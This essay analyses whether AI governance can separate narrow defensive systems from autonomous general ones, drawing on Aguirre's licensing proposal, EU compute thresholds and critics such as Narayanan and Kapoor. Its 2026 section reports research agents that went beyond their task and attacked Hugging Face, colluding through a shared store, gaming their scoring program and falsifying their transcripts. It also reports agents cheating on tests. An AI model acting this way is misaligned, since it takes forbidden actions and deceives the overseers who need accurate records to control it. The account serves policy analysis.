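# Separating Narrow Defensive AI from Autonomous General AI as a Basis for Governance

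## What is being separated from what

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would permit or encourage systems built for one job, especially a protective one, and would restrict or ban systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable. Supporters of these proposals hope to keep most of the benefits of AI without anyone building systems that people might lose control of.

It is easy to justify permitting a malware filter on a company's mail server. The filter compares each attachment with patterns learned from malicious and harmless files, computes a score, and blocks the attachment if the score passes a cut-off. It can do nothing else. Now suppose the company connects a general model to a computer and the internet, gives it a goal, and leaves it running for days. The model writes programs, runs them, reads the results, and revises its plan, and nobody approves the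 individual steps. A rule that treats these two systems differently looks simple to write.

The phrase "narrow defensive AI versus autonomous general AI" combines three distinctions: narrow or general, tool or agent, and defensive or offensive. Capability, meaning how well a system performs its tasks, is a fourth dimension. The two categories are difficult to separate because all four dimensions can vary independently, and many real systems are at the permitted end of one and the restricted end of another.

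This matters in law because a legal duty applies only to what its definition covers. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It also describes "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers choose a term to stand in for what worries them, and the technology then changes so that the term no longer matches the worry. For example, American export controls of the 1990s covered "high-performance computers" capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade.

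### Models, systems and scaffolds

An AI model is a program that developers train on data instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output scores better on some measure. A system is the product people use, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a content filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system containing several models, web access and an interface.

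A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a loop to act in. In a simple version, the scaffold sends the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model outputs a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends everything back, repeating this until the model signals that it has finished. A model in such a loop is an agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and reacting to the results.

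The same weights can power both a chatbot and an agent, and tests of the chatbot may reveal little about the agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a preliminary case against the common assumption that researchers can infer an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers to questions. The inference would hold only if behaviour stayed the same across changes in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, which the paper treats as an open empirical question. Even so, a regulator who classifies only the model leaves out part of what determines how the system behaves.

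Regulators often identify powerful models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) put the figure for models such as the GPT series, Claude and Gemini at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, matching that would take around a billion years. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Such a threshold is numerical, but it measures an input to the model and does not account for any scaffold built later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to work after the main training run and to extra computation at the time of use.

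### The three distinctions, and capability

Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks and cannot do others without retraining. Generality is the breadth of distinct tasks that a system can perform competently. Aguirre notes that a strong chess program may make moves no human could foresee, but it will only ever play chess, so people know its scope even when they cannot predict its output. The scope of a general system is uncertain. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it acquired abilities that they had neither intended nor predicted. European law uses the category "general-purpose AI model" for models that display significant generality and can go into many products.

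Autonomy is the degree to which a system plans and acts without a person approving each step. A passive tool supplies information and leaves the action to its user, while an agent acts. Aguirre treats this as a spectrum, which seems right, since a user can approve every command, approve only the risky ones, or check the work at the end of the week. Autonomy does not require generality. A self-driving car steers for hours without anyone approving its actions, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) classes it as narrow and leaves it out of scope.

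Defensive AI is AI meant to protect people or systems from harm. People disagree about whether a system counts as defensive because of its maker's purpose, its design, its effects or who uses it. Much of the disagreement arises because the same system can be used to protect or to harm, which is called dual use. For example, a program that finds security flaws can help one user repair them and another exploit them.

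Capability matters because a weak system can be general and autonomous without causing much concern. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre gives examples of systems that have mainly one of the three properties. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general, with little autonomy or capability. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, but he would prohibit only those with all three at a high level. He uses "Tool AI" for AI that stays under human direction and lacks this full combination. Tool AI is therefore a much wider class than narrow AI, and can include a knowledgeable general system that only answers questions.

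Superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, is at the top of the capability scale, though the bills of 2026 define it in different ways. At that level the dimensions may stop being independent. Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore document, define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and they take this to imply a high degree of autonomy. This is plausible, because much human work consists of running long projects without supervision. A developer can still withhold the tools and the loop, but the arrangement's safety then depends on the developer continuing to withhold them.

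### Eight combinations

If each of the three distinctions has only two values, there are eight kinds of system. The last column of the table shows where each kind falls under a literal reading of the slogan, which permits systems that are narrow and defensive and restricts those that are autonomous and general.

| Breadth | Mode | Purpose | Example | Under the slogan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Tool | Defensive | Malware filter | Permitted |
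| Narrow | Agent | Defensive | Automatic gun against missiles near a ship | Permitted |
| Narrow | Tool | Offensive | Program trained only to guess passwords | Unclassified |
| Narrow | Agent | Offensive | Drone that seeks out radar stations and dives on them | Unclassified |
| General | Tool | Defensive | Chatbot advising a hospital on its security settings | Unclassified |
| General | Tool | Offensive | Chatbot drafting letters for a swindler | Unclassified |
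| General | Agent | Defensive | Model that hunts for software flaws so that engineers can repair them | Restricted |
| General | Agent | Offensive | The same model breaking into networks for criminals | Restricted |

The slogan leaves half of the table unclassified. "Narrow defensive" leaves autonomy open and "autonomous general" leaves purpose open, so neither covers narrow offensive systems or general tools, such as ordinary chatbots. If each half of the slogan is instead read as shorthand for all three properties, the rule would permit only narrow defensive tools, restrict only general offensive agents and leave six of the eight kinds unclassified. That reading would also miss the point of the restriction, since people who fear losing control of a general agent fear it whatever the agent's purpose. Protective purpose seems to matter mainly as a reason to permit or encourage a system.

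Two of the classified rows also give awkward results. The slogan permits a gun that fires by itself. It restricts a general agent that looks for flaws in order to repair them, yet Bengio and colleagues, writing about general-purpose AI, list AI tools that favour defenders in cybersecurity among their research priorities. The table also relies on every system being either offensive or defensive, but many are neither until somebody uses them.

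### Seven test systems

The rest of the discussion tries each criterion on the same seven systems.

Two examples come from biology. A protein-structure predictor computes a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The best known is AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, which Aguirre gives as an example of narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists its successor, AlphaFold 3, among general-purpose systems because people can adapt such models to other tasks, like predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped proteins. A genome language model, such as Evo 2, learns from DNA sequences roughly as a chatbot's model learns from text. It can estimate how plausible a stretch of DNA is and propose new stretches. The same report lists Evo 2 as general-purpose too. Both systems are tools because they run only when a scientist makes a request, and whether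 they protect or endanger anyone depends on what the scientist does with the answers.

The malware filter and the ship's gun are the clearest defensive cases. Navies fit warships with automatic guns, such as the American Phalanx, because an incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to react. The crew switches the gun to automatic mode in advance. Radar then finds and tracks approaching objects, a computer uses their speed and course to determine whether they are threats, and the gun fires and corrects its aim. The system is extremely narrow, yet it fires without a person approving each shot.

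The same model can run as a chatbot without tools or as a coding agent. The chatbot can discuss almost any subject, but it produces only text, and a person has to read it and decide what to do with it. To build the coding agent, a developer puts the model into a scaffold with access to files and a command line, as in Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent can then edit a program, test it, read the error message and try again. Both systems have the same generality, weights and training compute.

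The seventh system is a general model with strong hacking ability that its developer offers only to vetted defenders, such as the engineers who maintain widely used software. Defenders need this help because, according to Bengio and colleagues, new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, and many scientists expect comparable offensive abilities to spread within months. The system is defensive because of who can use it and any conditions the developer attaches to their access, not because of anything in the model's weights.

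### How the idea developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI as a tool rather than as an agent, and in 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, revived the case for favoring defensive technologies in 2023. Between 2023 and 2025 Aguirre argued for closing the "gates" to autonomous general systems, partly through strict liability, which holds a party responsible for harm even if it was not careless. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting. In 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign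 group ControlAI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced American bills on 23 and 24 September that year. The British and American bills would forbid superintelligence and restrict its precursors, meaning capabilities, inputs or systems that could materially contribute to building it.

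### Rules by use and rules by developer

A legislature can regulate AI by use rather than by kind of system, demanding more of AI in hiring or lending than of AI in video games, whatever the underlying technology. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Systems that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants raise similar worries about fairness and due process, so one set of rules can cover them all. A general model may write both children's stories and legal briefs, which share no particular danger. The uses share technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, but Wang and colleagues consider these poor proxies for harm. They also hold that a general model remains general even after a developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) for one task.

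Their argument is strong for harms that arise in a particular use, such as a biased hiring decision. It is weaker for the danger that most concerns supporters of the split, because a highly capable agent could escape control inside the laboratory, before any customer has put it to a use that a rule could regulate.

Other laws set duties according to who builds the system. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares start-ups the cost of compliance. Revenue alone would be a poor guide to danger, since it would cover a large company's malware filter and miss a small company's autonomous agent. The Act partly avoids this problem by applying only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it also relies partly on a property of the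 model.

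## The case for separate rules

Supporters of separate rules for the two kinds of AI rely on five premises, although few of them set out all five in one place:

1. The gravest danger from AI comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability.
2. People can have most of the benefits of AI without building systems that combine all three.
3. Lawmakers can draw the line clearly enough for developers to know which side of it a system is on.
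4. Governments can enforce the line.
5. Drawing the line gives developers and states better incentives than they have now.

The premises do not all need to be equally secure. Someone who thinks autonomous general AI could end human control of the world will give up a lot to avoid it, so premise 2 need only be roughly true to persuade them, while someone who considers the danger remote will object to losing even one useful medicine. Premises 1 and 2 come first because a line that did not separate the danger from most of the benefits would be useless, even if it were clear and enforceable.

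### The triple intersection

Aguirre gives a detailed version of premise 1. He pictures autonomy, generality and intelligence (his word for capability) as three overlapping circles and places the most acute risks where all three overlap, the "triple intersection". An autonomous system acts before anyone has checked the action. If it is also general, its developers cannot list in advance the kinds of action it might take. If it is highly capable as well, it may succeed even when people try to stop it. Humans have all three properties, and Aguirre thinks the combination explains why people are so effective and why machines that had it could replace them wholesale.

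People keep some means of control over an AI system that lacks autonomy, generality or high capability. A personal assistant that books flights and fills in forms may be autonomous and general but weak, so its user can outthink and correct it. A self-driving car is autonomous and may drive very well, but it can only drive. A general and highly capable system that only answers questions depends on a person to act on the answers.

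Aguirre uses this picture to propose a licensing scheme based on how many of the three properties a system has in strong form. It relies on safety cases, which are documented arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low.

| Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
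| Two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus specifications such as a non-removable off-switch |
| Compute above the cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The cap is 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running the model, and it would stay in place until an international agreement raised it. Only systems that exceed the cap would be prohibited outright. A developer whose system had all three properties but stayed under the cap could still obtain a licence by guaranteeing that the risk of major harm was within authorised limits. Aguirre considers systems built by present methods unpredictable even in principle, so he presumably expects few such licences.

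Counting strong properties is easy to administer, but it treats the three properties as interchangeable. A narrow, passive expert virology system has one strong property, which puts it in the second-lowest tier. Aguirre says in a note that it should probably go higher.

His definition of strong autonomy causes more trouble. It covers systems that perform many-step tasks without much oversight, and also any system that people can "easily" make do so. He lists GPT-4 as a model without strong autonomy, but a recent model that runs for days once somebody adds a scaffold is harder to classify that way. Read literally, the definition could put a chatbot without tools in the same tier as a coding agent built from the same weights.

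Aguirre admits part of this difficulty. He writes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Bengio's Scientist AI is a similar proposal. If these methods fail, a single modification would move a general, capable, passive system into the triple intersection. That would badly weaken the argument, because generality and capability are the most useful pair of the three properties.

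Aguirre also argues that being a tool does not make an AI safe. Keep The Future Human compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw is dangerous in careless or malicious hands, but it does not go anywhere by itself. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today must find, pay and persuade a team of chemists, whereas a capable, obedient AI could supply the expertise without needing to be persuaded. Aguirre also expects tools to make fraud and impersonation more effective, displace many workers, and produce addictive content tailored to each person. He thinks whether people can manage all this is "a clear...maybe", provided that tools stay about as powerful as the leading systems of March 2025, when he was writing. Developers have since built much stronger models, so even that "maybe" is now less reassuring.

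### What happened in 2026

For years premise 1 rested mainly on reasoning about systems that did not exist. In July 2026 agents run by OpenAI broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in with help from a Redwood Research researcher. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account.

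OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and intended each agent to work in isolation. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. Agents given those exercises found traces of other agents in a shared software store and began leaving messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this traffic was about how to fool the program that scored the exercises, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how that program worked. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they took part anyway.

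All three properties seem to have contributed. The agents worked for days without a person approving their steps. OpenAI had asked them to exploit particular pieces of software, and they went on to organise teams, divide up research and look for ways to falsify their own records. They were also good enough at hacking to enter a real company's systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that before the investigation she had assumed a few agents had escaped separately, or one agent had spawned several others. She now calls the attack a major warning shot.

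Anthropic disclosed a problem similar to OpenAI's on 30 July, when it said that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The behaviour does not seem limited to hacking exercises. OpenAI said that its agents had also cheated in tests involving a protein database and a spreadsheet, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motives of AI agents, thinks the problem may therefore have deeper causes, Newsbeast reports.

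These incidents show that general, capable agents sometimes do serious things that nobody authorised. They cannot show that the combination of properties is to blame, because nobody tested a narrow system for comparison. Every agent had all three properties to some degree, so the incidents also do not show how much each one contributed. A better test would give three systems the same impossible exercise in the same faulty enclosure: a narrow program that looks for software flaws, a general model that needs a person's approval for each command, and the full agent. Researchers could then count each system's unauthorised actions. If the narrow program also got out and attacked a stranger, premise 1 would lose much of its support.

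Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, instead blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the breach. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that talk of autonomous machines conveniently excuses their maker. Better isolation probably would have stopped this attack, but that does not rule out premise 1. A malware filter in the same badly isolated environment would have kept scoring attachments, so the poor isolation was dangerous partly because of the kind of AI it was meant to contain.

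The breach also fell well short of a permanent loss of control. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied their weights out of OpenAI's infrastructure, so they kept running on computers the company controlled. METR's reconstruction also has limits, since its team spent six days at OpenAI and had AI agents that it describes as often unreliable read much of some 1,300 very long transcripts. The exact counts may change, but an error large enough to alter the general picture seems unlikely.

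### Benefits without the combination

For premise 2, Aguirre claims that tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". Part of his evidence is that some of the best specialised systems need little computation. AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP on his estimate for GPT-4. That is millions of times below his proposed cap. He also argues that the world already has experts, and that physicists, for example, do not need an artificial physicist but would gain enormously from better instruments. He cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought that language models of GPT-4's generation could by themselves support 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth.

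He concedes that cures for some diseases would arrive later. But he argues that if people wait until they can build more powerful systems safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards, whereas a disaster caused by haste might be permanent. This is a good argument about humanity's long-run prospects, but a poor one to offer a patient who will die during the wait. A government that adopted the policy would be accepting that delay on the patient's behalf.

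Premise 2 is harder to defend if the rules permit fewer kinds of system. Aguirre's Tool AI includes many general systems. A rule that favoured only narrow systems would need the much stronger premise that narrow systems alone can deliver most of the benefits.

### Specialised and general systems in science

AlphaFold is the best example for that stronger premise. Determining a protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years, and AlphaFold, which only predicts such structures, has saved biologists much of that work. The problem suited a narrow system because biologists had already published many thousands of solved structures, and a computer can score a predicted shape by comparing it with the measured one. Aguirre generalises from such cases, arguing that developers can construct a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task and train a narrow system to beat people at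 it. But much scientific work has no such score. Choosing research questions is one example, because there is no data set of correct choices to compare against.

Some tasks that seem narrow also need broad knowledge. Aguirre gives the example of driving. A fairly small system can drive reasonably well, but it needs extensive understanding of the world to become reliable enough for public roads. He suggests that developers could use half of their compute for general training and half for a small range of tasks. The resulting system might be superhuman at those tasks and near human level at others. It would no longer be narrow, but it could still be a tool.

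In mathematics, general models have caught up with specialised ones and probably passed them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems after people translated them into a formal language. A year later, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, solved five of six within the contest's time limit, working directly from the ordinary wording. The comparison is imperfect because the problems differed between the years.

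Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, have risen just as fast. Aguirre reported in March 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had solved 25% of the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected, 43-problem version of the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. These scores measure problem solving rather than discovery, because the problem setters already know the answers.

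The evidence from biology is less clear. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, then reported a Copenhagen group's claim that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute over credit bears on premise 2. If the Copenhagen scientists had done most of the work and Claude supplied a late step, Claude was a general tool used by experts, and Aguirre's rules would allow discoveries like this one. If Claude found the system largely by itself, the discovery is a benefit of the combination he wants to restrict. A single contested case cannot settle which reading is right.

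General models now reach some results that narrow ones have not, most clearly in mathematics. This is a strong objection to any policy that would permit only narrow systems. It is a weaker objection to Aguirre's version, since a model that answers a mathematician's question and leaves the mathematician to decide what to do with the answer may still be a tool. Laboratories also need not choose between the two kinds of system, because a general model can use a narrow one, for example by running a protein-structure predictor and interpreting the output. It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on autonomy. A proof may take hours of unsupervised reasoning, which most people would find harmless. A programme of laboratory experiments that ran unsupervised for months would be much closer to what Aguirre fears, and nobody has measured how much faster it would be than the same programme with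 scientists approving each stage.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that premise 1 identifies a real category of danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained under human control. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

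Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence reason that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and may then escape control. They have usually given up on keeping capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power of capable systems through familiar engineering methods: minimal permissions, automatic shut-offs, monitoring, and designs that make actions reversible. None of these methods requires a person to approve every step, which they think would either lose the benefits of automation or lead the person to approve steps without scrutiny.

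They also expect organisations to test a system on small matters before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole them, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. For this reason they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurement showed which.

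The July breach complicates this argument's case for gradual trust. Narayanan and Kapoor place both the benefits and the risks of AI mainly in deployment, when organisations put a system to use. But OpenAI had not deployed these agents. They attacked an outside company during one of the tests that should have revealed whether they were trustworthy. The engineering advice still looks sound. Stricter permissions on the shared software store might have prevented the agents from communicating at all, which is close to Khlaaf's point.

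Their second objection is to remedies such as licensing powerful AI and banning its open release, which they call nonproliferation. Such policies concentrate the technology in a few companies, so one leaked or faulty model can cause widespread trouble. They can also deprive defenders of useful tools. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to search open-source software for flaws. If the law denied engineers such models, determined attackers could still train their own.

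Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise is possible, because the measures that would contain a superintelligence often worsen ordinary misuse and inequality. Separate rules are in effect an attempt at that compromise, since they would tightly control a small class of systems and leave the rest widely available. This might work if the restricted class included only systems well beyond those that defenders now use. If it included the general agents that search for flaws in hospital or banking software, the warning about disarming defenders would fully apply.

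### The exchange over a ban

A similar disagreement took place in the online magazine Persuasion in 2026. Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, argued there for an international treaty prohibiting superintelligence. He wrote that international security assumes people control the most dangerous weapons. A nuclear warhead does nothing until someone decides to use it, but a superintelligent system would be an agent that could pursue its own objectives. Engineers cannot read most of what happens inside current models, and Miotti sees no prospect of a technical method for controlling far more capable ones. He therefore considers prohibition the only solution. He repeated the call in September, after the Hugging Face breach, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urging governments not to wait for another warning shot.

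A reply in Persuasion from a veteran of the computer industry disputes the danger and opposes the ban. The writer grants that someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but argues that others could use the same AI to develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one, so banning it would remove the protection along with the threat. The writer makes the same argument about asteroid strikes, climate change and the collapse of supply chains. The writer still wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether governments should forbid any kind of system in advance.

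The vaccine example works only if premise 2 is false. Miotti proposes to ban superintelligence, but not protein predictors, genome models or general assistants. If vaccine researchers can succeed with those, his ban would hinder them little. If a universal vaccine needs a system far more capable than any person, the ban would prevent it, and governments would have to weigh the vaccine against the chance of losing control of the system. The reply gives no reason to think that vaccines need such a system, though Miotti does not show that they can be developed without one.

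The writer also argues that modern AI is easier to inspect than older software, since users can read a chatbot's intermediate reasoning. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this, because in August METR reconstructed the July attack largely from such reasoning. But readable reasoning had not prevented the attack, and the agents had also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

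### Harm from narrow systems

Narrow systems can also harm many people. A computer worm can spread without general abilities, and in the 2000s worms aimed at Microsoft Windows infected large numbers of computers. Automated trading programs probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The algorithms that choose posts on social media are also narrow, and critics blame them for many social problems.

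Supporters of separate rules can accept all of this, because premise 1 is about the gravest danger, not every danger. They can add that narrow systems are usually easier to correct. After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. The trading programs did not search for ways around them, whereas a capable general agent might if a halt kept it from reaching its goal.

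This answer is much less convincing for a narrow tool that helps someone make a pathogen, because switching off the tool would not stop the pathogen. Separate rules for autonomous general systems would therefore leave this risk unaddressed unless lawmakers also restricted some narrow systems by name, as Aguirre's exception for virology implies.

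## Generality: when a system counts as narrow

Lawmakers who want lighter rules for narrow systems need a test for narrowness. They could look at what the developer trained the system to do, what the seller intends it for, or what it can do. These three tests give the same result for a malware filter, but often give different results for a product built by adapting a general model.

### Three tests

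The objective test classifies a system by its training. In the version Wang and colleagues use, developers of a task-specific system start with a task and collect examples of it, each with an input and a correct answer, such as a loan application and a record of whether the borrower repaid. They then train the system to reproduce the answers. Developers of general-purpose models instead use self-supervision, in which the answers come from the data itself. For example, a developer can hide words in ordinary text and train the model to fill them in. The developer picks no other task, but a model that fills gaps well in every kind of text builds an internal representation of language that it can also use to translate, summarise or write programs.

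A regulator could apply the objective test early, because the test needs only the training records, and a seller could not change the result by relabelling the product. But filling in missing words is also a single task with a clear score, so the test works only if the regulator also considers how varied the data are. A developer could also train one model on thousands of specific, labelled tasks, and the model would still be broad.

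The use test relies on the purpose the seller states in the contract, manual and advertising. It is easy to apply, and it suits harms that arise in a particular use. But it lets the seller decide whether a system counts as narrow. A company could take a model that writes malware well, sell it as a cooking assistant, and have it count as narrow.

The capability test measures generality by what a system does competently when people try to make it do things. Of the three tests, it is closest to the reason for caring about generality, which is that nobody can list in advance what a general system might do. It is also the hardest to apply. Testers can show that a system has an ability, but failing to find one does not prove it is absent, because they may have asked badly. They also have to decide how to count tasks, such as whether transcribing Swahili and transcribing English count as one task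 or two, and how much they may alter the system before testing it. Legislators have tried to address the question of alteration with phrases such as "can easily be modified".

Wang and colleagues explain why such testing works better on narrow systems. Evaluators of a loan-scoring system can hold back some past applications, run the system on them and count its mistakes. They know what to measure and which inputs to expect, and another team can repeat the test. Evaluators of a general model have no single task to score, so they test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that may be a poor measure of how the model performs in real work. A regulator could therefore confirm fairly easily that a malware filter works, but would struggle to establish everything a large language model can do.

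### A general model sold for one job

Suppose a software company downloads an open language model and trains it further on 50,000 radiology reports. It then sells hospitals a program that turns a radiologist's dictated notes into a finished report. The program accepts only dictation and displays only reports.

This product is narrow under the use test but general under the objective test because the company only fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained on text of every kind. Wang and colleagues take the latter view because a fine-tuned model still relies on its broad internal representation. The result of the capability test depends on what the testers examine. If they used only the hospital's interface, they would find a program that writes radiology reports. If they had the weights, they would probably find that the model could still write computer programs and answer questions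 about chemistry, though perhaps less well than before fine-tuning.

A rival company might train a small model from scratch on radiology reports alone. The two products could look identical to a radiologist, but a thief who took the rival's weights would get a report writer, whereas the first company's weights would provide a language model ready to put into a scaffold.

The right test depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent. A wrong report hurts a patient equally whichever model wrote it, so a health regulator has good reason to judge a system by its use. A rule meant to limit general systems should be based on what the weights can do, because the restriction to radiology is in the surrounding program and anyone who holds the weights can remove it. The company could claim much more credibly that its model is narrow if it showed that the model had lost its other abilities and would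 not regain them with a little more training.

### The European category

The EU AI Act comes close to adopting the capability test. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many kinds of downstream products. The definition applies regardless of how the developer places the model on the market, which rules out the use test. It mentions large-scale self-supervision as a typical feature rather than a requirement.

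Developers in this category may still build and sell their models, but they have to document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

"Significant generality" is too vague for a company to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add an indicative criterion, since the Commission did not think it feasible to list the tasks that make a model general. The criterion has two parts:

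- The developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train the model.
- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It chose language because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives models such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it performs only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it can still be general-purpose if it proves unusually versatile.

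The Commission illustrates the exceptions with eight hypothetical specialised models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Six meet the criterion. They transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in damaged parts of images, compose songs, or make sound effects. The Commission would still exclude them if that is all they can do well. The sound-effects model can also generate speech, but not well enough to hold a short conversation. The other two, for playing games and for modelling weather or physical systems, fail the criterion because they generate neither language nor images from text. The reasoning is not always consistent, since the Commission counts the image sharpener as meeting the criterion because it can generate images, although it makes them from other images and not from text.

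In these examples, the deciding test is whether the model "can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks". The compute figure creates a presumption, which a developer can rebut with evidence about capability. The examples are easy cases, however, because the developer trained each model specifically for its job instead of specialising an existing general model.

A higher threshold applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could have a significant impact across the EU's market or society. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it, and must then assess and reduce the risks. The developer can argue that the model is less capable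 than its compute suggests, but must supply evidence. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from this class, so a developer presumably could not avoid the classification by blocking every request outside one field.

Only general-purpose models can belong to the systemic-risk class. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model at the frontier of capability could in principle be too narrow to count as general-purpose. Such a model would escape both the duties for general-purpose models and the additional duties for systemic-risk models, however much compute its developer had used.

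None of these figures appears to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave both thresholds in April. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), whose data run to 30 July, also gives 10²⁵ for the presumption of systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

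### Working out the compute

For large language models of a common design, the dense transformer, the Commission gives this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are pieces of the data, such as short words or parts of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Computing the model's output takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

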